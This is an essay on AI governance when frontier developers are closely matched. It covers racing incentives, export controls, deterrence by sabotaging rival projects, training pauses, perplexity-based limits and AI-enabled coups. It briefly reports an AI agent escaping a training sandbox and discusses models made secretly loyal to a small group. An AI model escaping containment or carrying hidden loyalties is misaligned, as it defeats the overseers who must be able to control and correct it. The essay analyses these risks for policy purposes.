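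Much of the pressure to release comes from the close race. Buck and Anders expect a company whose AI put it clearly ahead to feel less need to release its best models. Its rivals would then learn less from it, which would help it stay ahead. Diffusion could therefore weaken just when one developer began to pull away, so the short lags of 2022 to 2025 can't tell us how fast followers would learn then. For now, competition limits what any one company can hide, because a follower that can't use Anthropic's next model can still study the models OpenAI and Google sell.

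## What does close competition imply for AI governance?

Most plans for governing AI assume that several companies and at least two countries will have advanced systems. This multipolar assumption leads governments to write rules for a group of companies, negotiate with rival states, and prepare for dangerous abilities that will eventually reach almost everyone. In September 2026, Donald Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei mentions in a footnote that the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

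The record most strongly supports preparing for dangerous abilities to spread. If one company restricts an ability, people may be able to download a model with a similar ability within a year. By Anthropic's account, the open-weight GLM-5.3 rivalled the company's withheld Mythos model at hacking after about five months. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or make them keep its safeguards. Restrictions at the leading companies therefore delay this spread by several months, which helps only if somebody uses the time. Software companies, for instance, could use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

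The record is less favourable to rules that cover only the leading American companies. Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia took part in the White House meeting on the accord, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. They include every company that has ranked first on Epoch AI's index since GPT-4, but none of the Chinese developers that were months behind. The accord's terms were also mild. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed them up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

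### Whether a short lead is worth racing for

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a simple game before they argue against it. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to race to AGI. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

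Country A does better by racing, whatever country B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both countries race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing while the rival holds back is worth 4. The winner might not be able to dominate anyone, might lose control of its own AI, or might provoke the rival into a war to stop it. If these dangers cut the payoff to 2.5, a country would do better to hold back if its rival did too, but would still do better to race if its rival raced. Its best choice would then depend on what it expected the rival to do. They accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that a country can influence its opponent's choice.

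Short leads strengthen their argument, because a winner only a few months ahead is less likely to be able to dominate. But someone who expects developers to diverge late can accept every lag measured since 2023 and still think winning is worth 4 or more.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) relies on the record more directly. He criticises what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead in AI. He first argues that the lead won't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. These appear to be Stanford HAI's Arena figures, which make the two countries look closer than Epoch AI's average lag of seven months does. Seven months is still short enough to support his argument, though less strongly, but the argument has the same weakness as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's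 in assuming that leads will stay short.

Abiri also argues that good regulation often speeds innovation up, but he notes that much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and some AI safety rules are meant to slow developers down. How much such rules shorten a country's lead depends on their form. A rule that holds back every American model for two months takes two months off the lead once, provided research continues in the meantime. A rule that makes American research 10% slower takes off more than a month every year, and would use up a seven-month lead in about six years if Chinese research carried on at full speed. A country with a short lead can therefore require a good deal of testing and stay ahead, but it can't slow its research for long unless its rivals slow down too.

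### Protecting the lead

Others conclude from the same short lags that the United States should guard its lead more carefully. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A country can spend time on safety without falling behind only if it has a lead. He therefore wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei also supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

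Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much time such measures could add. In its simple version, halving either the follower's own research or the rate at which it learns from the leader raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16. Halving both raises it to 24. Export controls mainly affect the follower's own research, while better security and limits on distillation reduce what it learns from the leader.

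Sixteen months would fall within Amodei's year or two. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is "nowhere near that long". The group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international deal. If China refused, the group would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

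On either view, protecting the lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety. If the leader keeps racing, the measures that protect its lead only widen the gap between the two countries. That would make a single-leader outcome more likely and give the weaker country more reason to fear it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect frightened rivals to stop any state that tries to gain dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

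Suppose a state starts a project that could give it superintelligence first. If the project works, the state might dominate its rivals, and if it goes wrong, everyone might face an AI that nobody controls. Its rivals therefore spy on the project and try to disrupt it secretly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that fails, they can openly attack the data centres' computers or power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the buildings. A state that expects this response gains little from starting the project. The threat is credible because large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

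The main objection is that rivals wouldn't know when to act. Nuclear powers threaten to respond to an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage has to come before the leader pulls away. A software feedback loop runs on chips that the leader already has, so it might leave few outward signs. Even insiders find such a loop hard to judge. METR's evaluators had extensive access to Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), yet they and the company's own researchers were still very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project and start a war, or wait until it was too late.

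Sabotage does only temporary damage if the developer has copies of its work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage is most credible while rivals are close enough to understand and disrupt each other's projects, which is also when a bid for dominance is least likely to succeed. It might discourage a state from openly building a giant data centre to win the race, but it is a poor defence against an existing company quietly speeding up its AI development.

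### Why parity makes restraint costly

A company that slows down alone in a close race loses its place and does little to delay the date when somebody builds dangerous AI. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them eventually signed. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone at once.

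A commenter on a post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, uses rough odds to explain the pressure to keep building. Suppose a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. By those numbers, the company makes the world less safe if it stops alone. But every company can see itself as the careful one, so the same reasoning keeps them all going, even if a slower pace would improve everyone's odds.

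Anthropic's training delay shows that a developer can give up much of a typical lead while barely postponing dangerous capabilities. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of the 84-day median lead between 2022 and 2025. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run and continued its other research.

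Anthropic may also have lost less ground to competitors than six weeks suggests. Another commenter asked whether it had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway, but outsiders can't tell. In another case of restraint, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that this came "at a real competitive cost".

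A delay that recurs with every new model has a larger effect. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait as an experiment. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each generation of AI has to wait before it helps build the next, which slows every turn of the feedback loop. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence. The table combines its results with Lifland's.

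| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (60-day wait) |

These figures are uncertain medians or single results from one model, and they assume that developers keep to the wait throughout takeoff. Even the longer wait falls short of Amodei's year or two. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies can spend on AI research.

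A waiting period that would be sensible for a group of companies can also backfire if only one country adopts it. In Gan's model, a similar rule lowers the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's if the follower keeps racing. The rule slows the leader most towards the end of takeoff, so the follower can catch up when its AI is very capable but less safe than the leader's. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns less from each month of safety research.

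### Agreed limits

If all developers slow down together, none of them has to lose its place. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

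OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes how well a pretrained model predicts text:

perplexity = e^loss

The loss is the same −log q(w) that distillation uses, averaged over the tokens of a test text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Benchmarks saturate, but perplexity can keep falling as models improve, which makes it useful as a long-term measure. Companies would have to test their models on the same text and count tokens the same way, because a model that splits text into smaller pieces usually has a lower perplexity per token.

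Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that loss would be a flawed basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't measure. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports his argument. Reinforcement learning produced its large gains in mathematics without changing the perplexity of the base model it started from, so a limit on perplexity alone would have missed one of the most important advances of the period.

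Close competition discourages developers from disclosing their progress. Outsiders need to know how fast a company is progressing to check that it is keeping to a limit, but its rivals want the same information. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the company's scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

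Another problem with agreements between countries is that cheating gets easier over time. In Gan's model, catch-up times shrink during a pause if both sides keep adding chips, so each has less time to respond to cheating and must monitor the other more closely. In Gan's main example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's preferred plan includes a five-year pause, which is longer than either. The payoffs in the model are assumptions, so the exact dates mean little. But the deadline arises because both sides keep adding chips, so an agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would last longer.

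Parity also makes an agreement harder to enforce. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up much sooner than one with less, so deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Close rivals also have the least time to react if the other side breaks an agreement, even though they have the most to gain from one.

### Many developers under one government

OpenAI writes in its November proposal that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". It does so in the market for AI, since a customer who dislikes one company's terms can go to another, but it is less clear that competition prevents a concentration of political power.

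The leading companies share suppliers and a government. Nvidia sells chips to most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's chips and the ones Google designs for itself. The US government can also restrict several of the companies at once. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's best models lasted twenty days, and that the government then restricted access to OpenAI's too. Open Magazine reports that Washington was considering whether to make the September accord legally binding.

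A government that can do this might also direct the companies' work or merge them, as Bostrom expected governments to try as takeoff approached. A merger would have a larger effect if the companies were close to equal. Suppose three equal companies pooled their chips in one project, and the level of AI that a given budget can reach kept growing 16-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration. Tripling the compute behind the best model would add log 3 ÷ log 16 years, or nearly five months, to its lead. Added to the average Chinese lag of seven months, that makes about a year, the low end of what Aschenbrenner thought could be decisive. A country could therefore get a longer lead without any new discovery, although real mergers are slow and messy, and the companies would lose the benefit of testing different ideas independently.

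Other democracies could do little to balance such a project, since only two countries were competing closely in these years. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European developers 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and finds that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

A small group inside one state could also misuse AI to seize power there. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed help from soldiers, officials and other supporters, any of whom might refuse. AI that can do these supporters' work removes this check. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company's leaders could make a model secretly loyal to them, and it would stay loyal after the army or the civil service adopted it. Or a few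 people could have sole access to AI that is exceptionally good at hacking, persuasion or military planning.

Bostrom thought that human groups would hesitate to use a decisive advantage partly because their members would fear one another, but a group that relies on loyal AI has much less to fear. To carry out a coup, the group would need better AI than the courts, the legislature and the rest of the army, which might have none, but it wouldn't need to be ahead of Google or China. Nobody has carried out a coup this way, so the argument is based on how past coups worked and on what AI may soon be able to do.

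Competition gives some protection against one group getting sole access to the most capable models, because while several companies sell comparable models, the opposition can buy them too. That protection weakens if companies keep their best models for internal use, or if the government is the only outside customer for them. Competition does not protect against a secret loyalty in a model that the army has already installed.

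### Policies for parity and for divergence

Independent evaluators inside the companies would be useful whether or not the race stays close. They can check that each company is keeping to a shared limit if it does, and they are the most likely to notice if one company starts to pull away, because they can see its unreleased models. Anthropic has promised evaluators access much like an employee's and has begun to work with them, and Amodei wants the law to require the same of every frontier developer. METR's experience suggests that evaluators should also be able to give their full evidence to a public body that keeps it confidential, so that protecting a company from its rivals doesn't also hide it from oversight. That body should answer to the legislature as well as the president, or it could become another way to concentrate power.

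Defences against hacking and engineered diseases also make sense whether competition stays close or one developer comes to dominate. They are essential if dangerous abilities keep spreading from the leading developer to others within a year. If one developer pulled far ahead, the others would still reach today's most dangerous abilities before long. Stronger defences would also leave a dominant developer with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

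Safeguards against coups should also not depend on how many companies are at the frontier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, that independent experts audit models for secret loyalties, and that no office has sole access to the strongest systems. Governments would find these rules easier to adopt while the companies are still closely matched, because no company or official yet has an overwhelming advantage to give up.

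In a close race, better security for model weights prevents a thief from undoing a careful company's restraint. But if one company pulls ahead, that security also helps it keep its lead over rivals. Export controls have a similar effect between countries. Both policies are safer when combined with inspections of what the leader is doing.

A power to slow AI research would also be useful in both cases, but governments probably have to create it before they need it. While the race is close, companies have a reason to accept a limit that also binds their rivals. In September, Parekh reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind took no more than a day to publicly agree with Amodei's call to slow down. A company that had pulled ahead would have much less reason to accept a limit, and might be able to resist one.
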